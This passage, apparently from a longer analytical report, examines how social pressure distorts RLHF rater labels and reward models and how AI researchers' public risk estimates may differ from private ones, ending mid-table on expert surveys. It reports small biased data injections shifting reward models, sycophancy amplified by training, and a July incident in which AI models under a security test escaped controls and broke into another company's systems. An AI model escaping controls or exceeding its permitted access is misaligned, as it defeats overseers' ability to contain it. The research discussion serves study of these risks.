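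The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, and they accepted that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. The original result is best read as showing what can happen when the judge knows too little. It doesn't establish how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one thing at a time. In the table, a new audience means that different people can see the rater's answer, while the items and instructions stay the same.

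| Explanation | New audience | Same item again | Same meaning, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Shifts toward what the audience seems to want | Same answer, if the audience is the same | Same answer, if the rater still recognizes the approved one |
| No view | No consistent shift | Changes at random | Changes at random |
| View formed on the spot | No consistent shift | May change | Often changes with the wording |
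| Different reading of the criterion | Same answer | Same answer | Changes if the new wording clarifies the criterion |
| Sincere liking for flattery | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer, if it still flatters |
| Misled by the model | Same answer | Same answer, until the rater learns of the error | Changes if the error becomes easier to see |

Only falsification predicts that answers will move in a particular direction when the audience changes and the content does not. In real experiments, however, an audience can also make raters more careful. They might then catch errors they would otherwise have missed, which would shift their answers toward the truth. Almog's image-labeling experiment avoids this problem because people who expected a review became less accurate.

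A rater with no preference can also appear to be falsifying one. If she doesn't care which of two poems wins, she may pick the one her reviewer would like when her answer is public, and pick at random when it is private. Researchers can check for this by asking her the same question privately more than once. If her private answers are stable and differ from her public one, she is probably hiding her real preference.

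Asking a rater to repeat her judgments for the same audience would not reveal consistent falsification. Suppose she judges 100 pairs of answers about immigration and always marks the neutral answer, although she privately prefers the blunter one in 30 pairs. If the same pairs return a week later, reordered or slightly reworded, she will mark the neutral answers again. Her labels will be 100% consistent and will fit together as if she firmly believed in neutrality, even though 30 of them are false.

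An honest colleague who is torn over 20 of the pairs and picks at random on those will reverse about ten of his choices and score 90% for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving more weight to consistent raters when training a reward model. Here, that would give the falsifier's labels more weight than her honest colleague's.

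## What distorted labels do to a reward model

Careless raters do less damage to a reward model than cautious ones. Suppose 60% of raters privately prefer answer A to answer B. If every rater accidentally marks the wrong answer 10% of the time, the share of labels for A is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but a quarter of A's supporters mark B because it looks more respectable. A's share falls to

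0.6 × 0.75 = 45%

The score gap that best fits the labels is the natural logarithm of the odds, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example:

| Labels | Share for A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports their preference | 60% | +0.41 |
| Everyone errs 10% of the time | 58% | +0.32 |
| A quarter of A's supporters mark B | 45% | −0.20 |

The accidental errors narrow A's lead, while the misreporting puts B ahead. The order reverses because the misreported labels all favor B, not because misreporting produces more false labels here (15% against 10%). If raters erred at random 15% of the time, A would still get 57%, and it would stay ahead at any error rate below 50%. When only A's supporters misreport, A and B tie once one in six of them does it, which makes only 10% of the labels false.

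A developer who knows how often labels flip at random can correct for it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows for direct preference optimization. But the same correction would make the error from misreported labels worse. If the developer assumed 10% random error, the correction would turn the 45% into about 44%, slightly further from the true 60%. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warned that if a systematic bias keeps someone from choosing what they prefer, an algorithm that treats their choices as noisy may conclude that they don't prefer it.

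Collecting more labels doesn't help either. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the developer might suspect that B's lead is due to chance. With 10,000 labels, it is about half a point, so the developer will be confident in the wrong answer.

### Why the labels cannot reveal the pressure

Suppose each answer has a value r, which is how good raters privately think it is, and a social acceptability s, measured in the same units. If raters answer according to r + s, then

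P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(r_A + s_A) − (r_B + s_B)]))

The reward model has only one score for each answer, which can be called q. Its formula is otherwise identical, so with enough labels the best fit is

q_A − q_B = (r_A − r_B) + (s_A − s_B)

In the example, the private gap is +0.41 and the fitted gap is −0.20, so acceptability contributed −0.61.

A second group of raters who felt no pressure, but sincerely valued each answer at the first group's r + s, would choose A exactly as often. The developer could not tell from any number of labels which group produced them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited, exhaustive data would be enough to recover the underlying reward. Labels from a single setting therefore do not identify r.

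*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who misperceive their own experiences. Suppose a diner chooses repeatedly between two restaurants where 80% and 60% of the meals are good, but he registers only half of the good meals as good. His experience will be the same as that of an unbiased diner choosing between restaurants where 40% and 30% of the meals are good. If the two diners start with the same expectations and learn in the same way, an observer who sees only where they eat can do no better than guess which one is biased. The diner's bias is a sincere mistake rather than a response to social pressure, but the observer faces the same problem.

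*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that the problem is more general. Nobody can infer what people want from their behavior without assuming something about how they err, and watching them do many different tasks doesn't necessarily help. The usual way of training a reward model assumes that raters err only at random. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly making this kind of assumption did much more harm than the irrational behavior itself. A developer who knew s could subtract it and recover r.

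### What a different audience would reveal

To estimate s, a developer needs to vary it while holding r fixed. The developer could randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs either in private or in front of a reviewer. If 60% choose A in private and 45% choose it in front of the reviewer, the score gap changes by −0.61, which is the contribution of acceptability.

*Social Image and Economic Behavior in the Field* (Bursztyn and Jensen, 2017), an economics paper on social pressure, models a choice as depending on its private benefits and drawbacks plus a social term. The social term is the product of three factors: how much the person cares about the audience's opinion, how desirable they think it is to be seen as a certain type of person, and how likely the audience is to infer that type from the choice. The term is zero if nobody can observe the choice.

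In *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, the same economists offered 11th-grade students a free online course to prepare for a college entrance test. The sign-up sheets differed only in how strongly they emphasized that classmates would not learn of the decision. Sign-ups were 11 percentage points lower in non-honors classes when the decision was public, but the audience made no difference in honors classes. Every student was offered the same course, so its value can't explain the gap.

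The comparison is harder to interpret if anything besides the audience changes. Bursztyn and Jensen give the example of an American food assistance program that replaced paper stamps with payment cards. More people might have enrolled because the cards were more discreet, or because they were easier to use. Similarly, if a developer compared reviewed raters at one vendor with unreviewed raters at another, the two groups might have different tastes.

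The new audience must also want something different from the old one. If a developer replaces one reviewer who likes neutral answers with another who does too, the labels will stay the same however strong the pressure is. Biechy and colleagues describe a similar failure in a test that makes a choice turn out badly several times in a row to see whether the person gives it up. The test can expose someone who explains away bad meals at a favorite restaurant, but not someone who overlooks good meals, because that person notices bad ones as readily as anyone else.

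Varying the answers rather than the audience would help identify which features raters reward. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that if two features of a text always occur together, no data set can separate their effects, and they recommend deliberately collecting data in which such features occur separately. If every neutral answer about immigration is also longer, a developer could write some short neutral ones. The new labels would show whether raters reward neutrality or length, but not whether those who reward neutrality do so sincerely.

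### When the social term does no harm

If both answers are equally acceptable, as is probably true of most pairs of poems, s cancels out. If the more acceptable answer is also the one most raters prefer, s exaggerates its lead but does not change the order.

Sometimes developers want s in the score. Suppose a rater privately laughs at a racist joke but rates a polite refusal higher because a reviewer will see the label. The developer wants the model to refuse, so the rater's caution improves the training data. In Coyne's terms, a rater who applies the developer's policy is supposed to set r aside.

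This defense works only if the raters' audience wants what the developer wants. A reviewer at a data vendor may reward refusals to answer harmless medical questions, even when the developer wants the model to answer them. The defense also fails if the developer is trying to learn what users want, since users will read the answers in private.

### Swapping labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu also tested how many bad labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 of Anthropic's public training comparisons, swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) on the results.

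The reward signal was measured as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in 8,552 untouched test pairs. According to a fitted curve, this gap halved when errors were added to 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. These errors were in addition to any already in the data, where Anthropic's researchers and the annotators had agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

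Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random errors mostly shrink the gap between the two scores without reversing it. For example, if 73% of honest labels favor one answer, the fitted gap is 1. Swapping 30% of the labels at random leaves about 59% favoring that answer and cuts the gap to 0.37, but that answer still scores higher.

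The damage showed when Wu used the reward models to select outputs. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model chose the answer it scored highest from samples of increasing size, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less selection improved the answers. With 50% swapped, selection did no better than picking at random. Yet every corrupted model gave its chosen answers higher scores as the sample grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

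Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising because false labels on clear cases might seem more misleading. The experiment would be worth repeating on other data. If the result holds, it is a concern for contested prompts, where a little pressure is most likely to change a rater's choice.

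Wu didn't favor any particular kind of answer when making these swaps, so none of them imitated social pressure. Pressure in one direction could be even harder to notice. If the test labels come from the same raters as the training labels, a reward model that has learned their misreporting will predict the test labels better than one that has learned their real preferences. In the opening example, most raters prefer A, but always picking A would match 45% of the test labels, while always picking B would match 55%.

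Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, came closer to imitating a directional bias. They started with about 71,600 comparisons, removed those containing lists, and added a few in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same text without one. A reward model trained only on the filtered comparisons scored the list version higher in 51% of test pairs. Adding roughly 100 biased comparisons (0.14%) raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%.

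Such a small number of examples was enough partly because nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. Real data would contain many comparisons in which a plain answer beat a list. But data on socially loaded topics may resemble the experiment's data more than data on the average topic does. Comparisons about immigration could be a tiny part of a data set, and if most of them lean the same way, millions of labels on coding and cooking will do little to correct that lean.

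### Can training magnify a small bias?

Reward models can rely on superficial features more than the people they are supposed to imitate do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while otherwise keeping the content as similar as possible. They then compared people's choices between the versions with the choices of reward models and general-purpose chatbots acting as judges. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases.

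Technical jargon is the most suggestive case. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. The trained models favored jargon so much more than people did that they disagreed with the human majority on over half of the test pairs. Training may have turned a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the scores, though the answers with jargon in the training data may also have been better in other ways.

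A small social bias could grow in the same way if socially acceptable answers share a recognizable style. Suppose raters slightly overstate how much they like answers that say there are good arguments on both sides. A reward model might learn to reward the phrase itself, even in an answer about whether vaccines cause autism, where it would be false.

The evidence on flattery makes this less certain. Flattery is the most obviously social of the features tested, and the reward models favored it about as often as people did. But the chatbots acting as judges favored it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Whether a bias grows seems to depend on the feature and the model.

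The next stage of training can enlarge a bias even if the reward model has copied it exactly. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point. If λ is the strength of this penalty, then in the ideal case

odds of A over B after training = odds before × exp((q_A − q_B) / λ)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula to explore what would happen if stressful work changed raters' judgments. They have no measurements of this effect, but their arithmetic applies to any shared pressure. If a fifth of labels come from raters under pressure, and the pressure moves those raters' choices toward one answer by 15 percentage points, the overall share of labels favoring that answer rises by 3 points. Going from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the score gap. With λ at 0.1, however, that increase multiplies the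 odds of the favored answer by about 3.3, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often would give the favored one 77% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this stage with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. The experiment does not show why agreement scored higher on some questions, and raters who sincerely like agreement would also produce this result.

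Finished chatbots also seem to lean toward socially desirable opinions. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found that three language models, answering as members of the American public, favored socially desirable answers more than real respondents to a 2020 election survey did. The respondents may also have adjusted their answers to be more acceptable, in which case the models were even further from private opinion. But the study did not show that rater labels caused this tendency, and the models could have learned it from ordinary text.

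### How much would a given bias matter?

The table below uses hypothetical numbers because nobody has measured these biases in raters. In it, 55% of raters privately prefer A in a contested comparison and 90% in a lopsided one, and pressure moves 2, 5 or 15 of every 100 labels from A to B. List experiments in other populations typically find biases under 10 points, so 15 would be unusually strong pressure. The last column applies the formula above, with λ = 0.1, to a language model that gave A and B equally often before training.

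| Comparison | Bias, in points | Labels for A | Score gap | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 0 | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| Contested | 2 | 53% | +0.12 | 77% |
| Contested | 5 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Contested | 15 | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| Lopsided | 0 | 90% | +2.20 | over 99.9% |
| Lopsided | 2 | 88% | +1.99 | over 99.9% |
| Lopsided | 5 | 85% | +1.73 | over 99.9% |
| Lopsided | 15 | 75% | +1.10 | over 99.9% |

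The last column depends heavily on λ. If λ were 1, the trained model would give A exactly as often as the labels favor it, so a 15-point bias would lower A's share by 15 points in both comparisons. The calculation also treats each pair separately, but a real reward model learns from many prompts at once, which can dilute a bias or spread it to other topics.

The order of the answers doesn't depend on λ. A bias of 5 points can reverse a comparison only if fewer than 55% of raters privately prefer the more popular answer. The prompts at risk are therefore those where raters are closely divided in private and one answer is plainly more respectable. These include questions about immigration or religion, requests for dark jokes, and borderline medical questions where refusing looks responsible. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree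 more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so close divisions are probably common among them. The bias won't reverse comparisons on requests for help with arithmetic, where nearly everyone prefers the correct answer, or with planning a murder, where nearly everyone prefers the refusal.

A developer looking for such effects would need to check each topic separately. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred text that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred text that fit stereotypes about gender and professions. The two tendencies nearly canceled out in the overall score. Raters may have been more careful about race and religion because those topics feel riskier, but sincere raters could also have produced this pattern.

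## Pressures on AI experts, and what they say in private and in public

A rater usually has one audience that matters, the reviewer or client who sees the label, but an AI expert has several, and they don't all want the same answer. An engineer at an AI company might give her estimate of extinction risk to her team, a conference audience, a reporter and an anonymous survey, and have a different reason to adjust the number each time.

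### Reasons to sound less worried

An expert may fear looking alarmist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes extinction from AI as a claim that circulated among researchers for years but that people mostly couldn't make in politics without risking their careers. An expert who thinks colleagues or officials regard the idea as science fiction can protect her reputation by giving a low estimate of the risk.

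Employers can also give experts a reason to hold back in public. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI risk. This could count as pressure even if Google never threatened him, because the fourth of Blair and colleagues' conditions is that respondents expect their answer to harm themselves or someone else, and harm to Google would be enough. In video testimonials described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that AI companies celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

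Some pressures are contractual. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. The following month, current and former OpenAI and DeepMind employees published an open letter, covered in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems and urged better protection for whistleblowers. A confidentiality agreement may bar an employee from revealing test results but not from stating a probability. But if her estimate depends on those results, she may prefer to say nothing, which would be self-censorship rather than falsification.

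### Reasons to sound more worried

A safety researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% may seem to be saying that her work hardly matters. Most of her colleagues and funders think the work matters a great deal, so she could lose standing or a grant by giving a low number.

Critics of the AI companies also suspect a commercial motive. Some critics mentioned in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor large incumbents. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that venture capitalists invest billions more whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone.

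A frightening product can also repel investors. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the researcher's warning might complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Equity could therefore push an employee's risk estimate either way. She would have a motive to give a high number if she expected the warning to impress investors, and a low one if she expected it to bring a ban.

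Social surroundings can lead people to sincerely hold higher estimates of AI risk. Nathan Lambert, whose RLHF course came up earlier, thinks that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their understanding of technical progress (Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*). A new employee there might falsify their view by repeating a high estimate just to fit in, or might come to believe the estimate.

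### One expert, five audiences

For an imaginary engineer at an AI company, the four conditions give a different result for each audience. The entries are guesses about a typical case.

| Audience | Can it link the number to her? | Answer it seems to want | Cost of disappointing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical colleagues at a conference | Yes | Low | Looking alarmist |
| Safety researchers at a workshop | Yes | High | Looking complacent, losing a grant |
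| Her employer | Yes, if she speaks publicly | Unclear | Promotion, value of her equity |
| A reporter | Yes | Striking | Being left out of the story |
| An anonymous survey | Only if confidentiality fails | Unclear | Little |

Suppose an AI expert privately thinks the risk is 8%. She might say 5% at a conference, 15% at a workshop and 8% on a survey. Whether she publicly understates or overstates her own estimate would then depend on the event. The same holds for a whole field, so nobody can assume that experts' public estimates are too low or too high without knowing whom they were addressing.

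### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate against the competitive pressure they face, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the hazards keep working because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

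Coxon wrote in one post that many leaders and senior scientists at the companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although in private he heard them admit to being afraid. This is firsthand testimony, but he named nobody, so outsiders can't compare a particular person's private and public statements. His description also fits both vague statements and false ones. An executive who privately puts the risk at 20% and tells a reporter that it is "serious" has been vague but truthful. If the reporter asks for a number and the executive says 2%, that is knowledge falsification.

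Some evidence suggests that Coxon himself was sincere. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up shares is better evidence of sincerity than a promise to be honest, though it isn't evidence of what his colleagues believe. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and Fortune (2026) complained in a column that his thread described "broad ideas" rather than specific wrongdoing.

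Several of the people who replied still worked at Anthropic and had jobs to lose. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied 83 minutes after the post about phrasing, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anna Wang of Anthropic said Coxon's view was common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers there shared it.

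Not everyone who sympathized gave a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. If a survey had required a figure, he would have had to make one up, and it would have revealed little about any views he was hiding.

Later in September the nonprofit Palisade Research released the testimonials covered by The Jerusalem Post. In one, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct". He came close to saying that researchers had not been direct enough before.

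The press did not always report these statements accurately. In the CNN article *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman wrote that Hubinger put the chance under 10%, when his post said it was over 10%. They did include his follow-up, citing an Anthropic report that said current AI systems have little chance of gaining dangerous power.

### Those who disagreed

Lambert considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks deserved debate. He accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies agreed with Coxon, but was unsure whether they were a majority. Marcus rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030, but valued the thread as evidence of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

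Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Security specialists were more measured. Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, which better security practice might address, but he declined to predict the future.

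All of these critics worked outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Perhaps few people inside shared their view. But an Anthropic employee who thought the risk negligible would have had good reason to keep quiet that week, because the head of alignment science had publicly put it above 10% and a colleague had reported that senior staff were the most concerned. In that setting, skeptics rather than worried employees might falsify their views, so the number of researchers who spoke up can't show how many such skeptics there were.

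### Was it a cascade?

One way to explain these events, using Kuran's threshold model, is that researchers had long been hiding their fears and each public statement made the next one less risky. If so, the speakers should have held their views privately for some time, and those with less to lose should have spoken first.

The order of the posts partly fits the idea that people speak up once others have made it safer. Coxon, who had just resigned, posted first, Hubinger, a team leader, followed, and other employees joined in over the next day. Wolfe was responding to Hubinger's post rather than Coxon's, as we would expect if a serving leader's statement made it safer for others to speak. But people also reply quickly to any widely read post.

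The starting point fits less well, because many insiders had already spoken. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. CNN later reported nearly 1,400 signers. Anyone who was waiting for a few hundred colleagues to go first could have spoken in July. However, the letter was about pace, and signing it may take less nerve than naming a probability of extinction.

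There is also little sign that the researchers were hiding their fears from one another. A researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that the subject was common at Silicon Valley parties, and that anyone would notice within "a few hours" how worried people were, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). The researcher also said that a majority would admit "some chance" of AI killing everyone, which could mean 0.1% or 30%. If this account is right, it was outsiders who didn't know about these fears. A cascade of public statements can still happen when everyone in a group knows the others' views but waits for someone else to speak first, but the group's members would learn little from those statements.

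One rival explanation is that new evidence changed people's minds. Hours before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. There was a good deal of new evidence, including a July incident in which OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their controls and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon said this incident helped spur him to speak.

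People who have changed their minds were not necessarily hiding anything before. But it is easier to say "I have changed my mind" than "I kept this from you", so even these statements don't show whether they had hidden their views.

Another possibility is that the press and social media picked out dramatic statements. Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg reports that a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic drew about 1 million in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning reached more people because the American public had meanwhile turned against data centers. Lambert points out that Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal. These factors help explain why so many people heard the warning, but they explain much less about why experts agreed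 with it.

Lichtenberg connects the reaction to the availability cascade, another of Kuran's ideas, which he developed with Sunstein. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so their private beliefs change. In the cascades Kuran used to explain revolutions, people reveal beliefs they already had. Both produce a sudden rise in public agreement. An availability cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence for or against the risk.

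The last rival, that the speakers had said the same things before, can be checked against the record:

- Hinton had earlier put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In the week of Coxon's resignation he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, which is no higher.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".
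- Christiano published an estimate of 22% for an AI takeover in April 2023. The new part of his September statement was how soon he thought it could happen.
- Hubinger published an essay in November 2025 under the title "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem". His September post added a probability and reached a far larger audience.

The best-known speakers were mostly repeating views they had already published, with more urgency. A sudden release of hidden opinion is therefore unlikely to explain the most prominent statements. Coxon could still be right, since someone can give a frank estimate in one interview and a bland answer in the next. If there was a cascade, it was probably among less senior employees, whom reporters had seldom asked before.

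### Unnamed employees in November

Two months later, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

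Anonymity should have made these people more candid, because their employers couldn't tell who had said what. But they were not a random sample. People who talk to reporters about internal debates are likely to feel strongly about them, and the report doesn't give the share of employees who agreed. If two companies had 5,000 employees between them and only 1% held such fears, that would be 50 people, about twice the number needed for two dozen sources.

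The report is more useful for comparing what people say anonymously and under their own names. The unnamed employees' warnings about the danger itself were only somewhat stronger than those of the named ones, since Hubinger had already written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. But they criticized their bosses much more harshly. Several said that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Employees would have the most reason to hide these opinions. The criticisms also seem to conflict with Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned, although Marks may have meant senior researchers rather than executives.

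### Guessing what colleagues think

When people hide their opinions, they can create pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. A researcher might worry about extinction, hear nobody else mention it at conferences, and conclude that she is unusual. If her colleagues are equally worried and reason the same way, each will stay silent because the others do.

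A survey can look for such errors by asking people for their own view and their guess at everyone else's. The NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues ran in 2022, asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, whether they agreed with a series of contested statements. For many of the statements, respondents also guessed how many others would agree. The survey had 480 participants, but its main results cover the 327 who had published at least two papers in the field's leading venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible.

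The gap was especially large for a statement that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but 17% did. They also overestimated how useful their colleagues considered benchmarks (the standard tests for comparing models) and underestimated how much they valued linguistic structure and work with other disciplines.

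Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This figure measures only what respondents said they thought. The gaps the survey highlighted concerned research methods, so the survey is weak evidence that these researchers misjudged one another's fears.

A large gap between what researchers believe and what they think their colleagues believe does not prove that anyone is hiding an opinion. Suppose 17 of 100 researchers believe in scaling, but they work at the richest companies and give half of the field's talks. Their colleagues would guess that about half the field believes in scaling, even though everyone has spoken frankly. Survey respondents may also hold different views from the rest of the field, especially when only 5% of it takes part. Hidden opinions would produce the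 same gap, so finding one is a reason to look for falsification. Researchers still have to show that people answer differently when nobody can identify them.

The survey predates ChatGPT. After the letters and resignations of 2026, AI researchers probably know far more about how worried their colleagues are, at least inside the companies where people have spoken up.

### Self-censorship in other sciences

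Some of the best evidence that scientists keep quiet for social reasons comes from psychology. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark and colleagues (2024) asked 470 professors about ten controversial empirical conclusions. For each conclusion, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false. Almost all worried about social sanctions if they stated their beliefs, and tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones.

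Professors who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true also reported censoring themselves more, which makes taboo views look rarer than they are. Similarly, a survey understates concern about AI risk when worried researchers skip the question.

An earlier study is closer to what Coxon described. In 2008 the sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed American health researchers whose government grants had come under political attack a few years earlier. About half of the 82 respondents said they now removed potentially controversial words from the titles or abstracts of their proposals, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. Although rewording a title doesn't misrepresent any findings, dropping a topic prevents some findings from being made at all.

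Both studies rely on scientists' reports of their own silence, and neither included AI researchers. The psychologists feared sanctions even with tenure, which suggests that AI researchers with secure jobs could also hold back their opinions. Which opinion they would hold back depends on where they work. A researcher in a skeptical university department may be embarrassed to give a high estimate of the risk, and one on a safety team may be embarrassed to give a low one.

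## What surveys of AI experts found, and what else moves their numbers

In the survey that Sandle covered in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In a 2024 survey of thousands of researchers, only about 3% named existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) as their main worry. A reader who saw both figures might think that researchers hid their fears in 2024 and have since stopped doing so.

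But the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, or asked questions different enough that one person could honestly give both answers. Researchers may also have changed their minds. Falsification can explain only the part of the difference that remains after accounting for these possibilities.

The November figure is hard to interpret even on its own. "Slowing or stopping" covers both someone who wants a few more months of safety testing and someone who wants a permanent ban. Either might think extinction very unlikely and worry mainly about jobs. After the resignations and open letters of 2026, some researchers also probably found it easier to say they favored a slowdown, and others may have found it awkward to oppose one. To judge how well the figure represents the field, a reader would need to know who paid for the survey, whom the organizers invited, how many replied and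 how the question was worded.

### Three surveys compared

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey. The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from a longer list of people who had recently posted AI papers online, and offered no payment. Of the 4,260 people whose replies they analyzed, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and existential risk came to 3.4%.

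Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated".

The third survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, produced the 5% median that made headlines. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 round as "coming soon".

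| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
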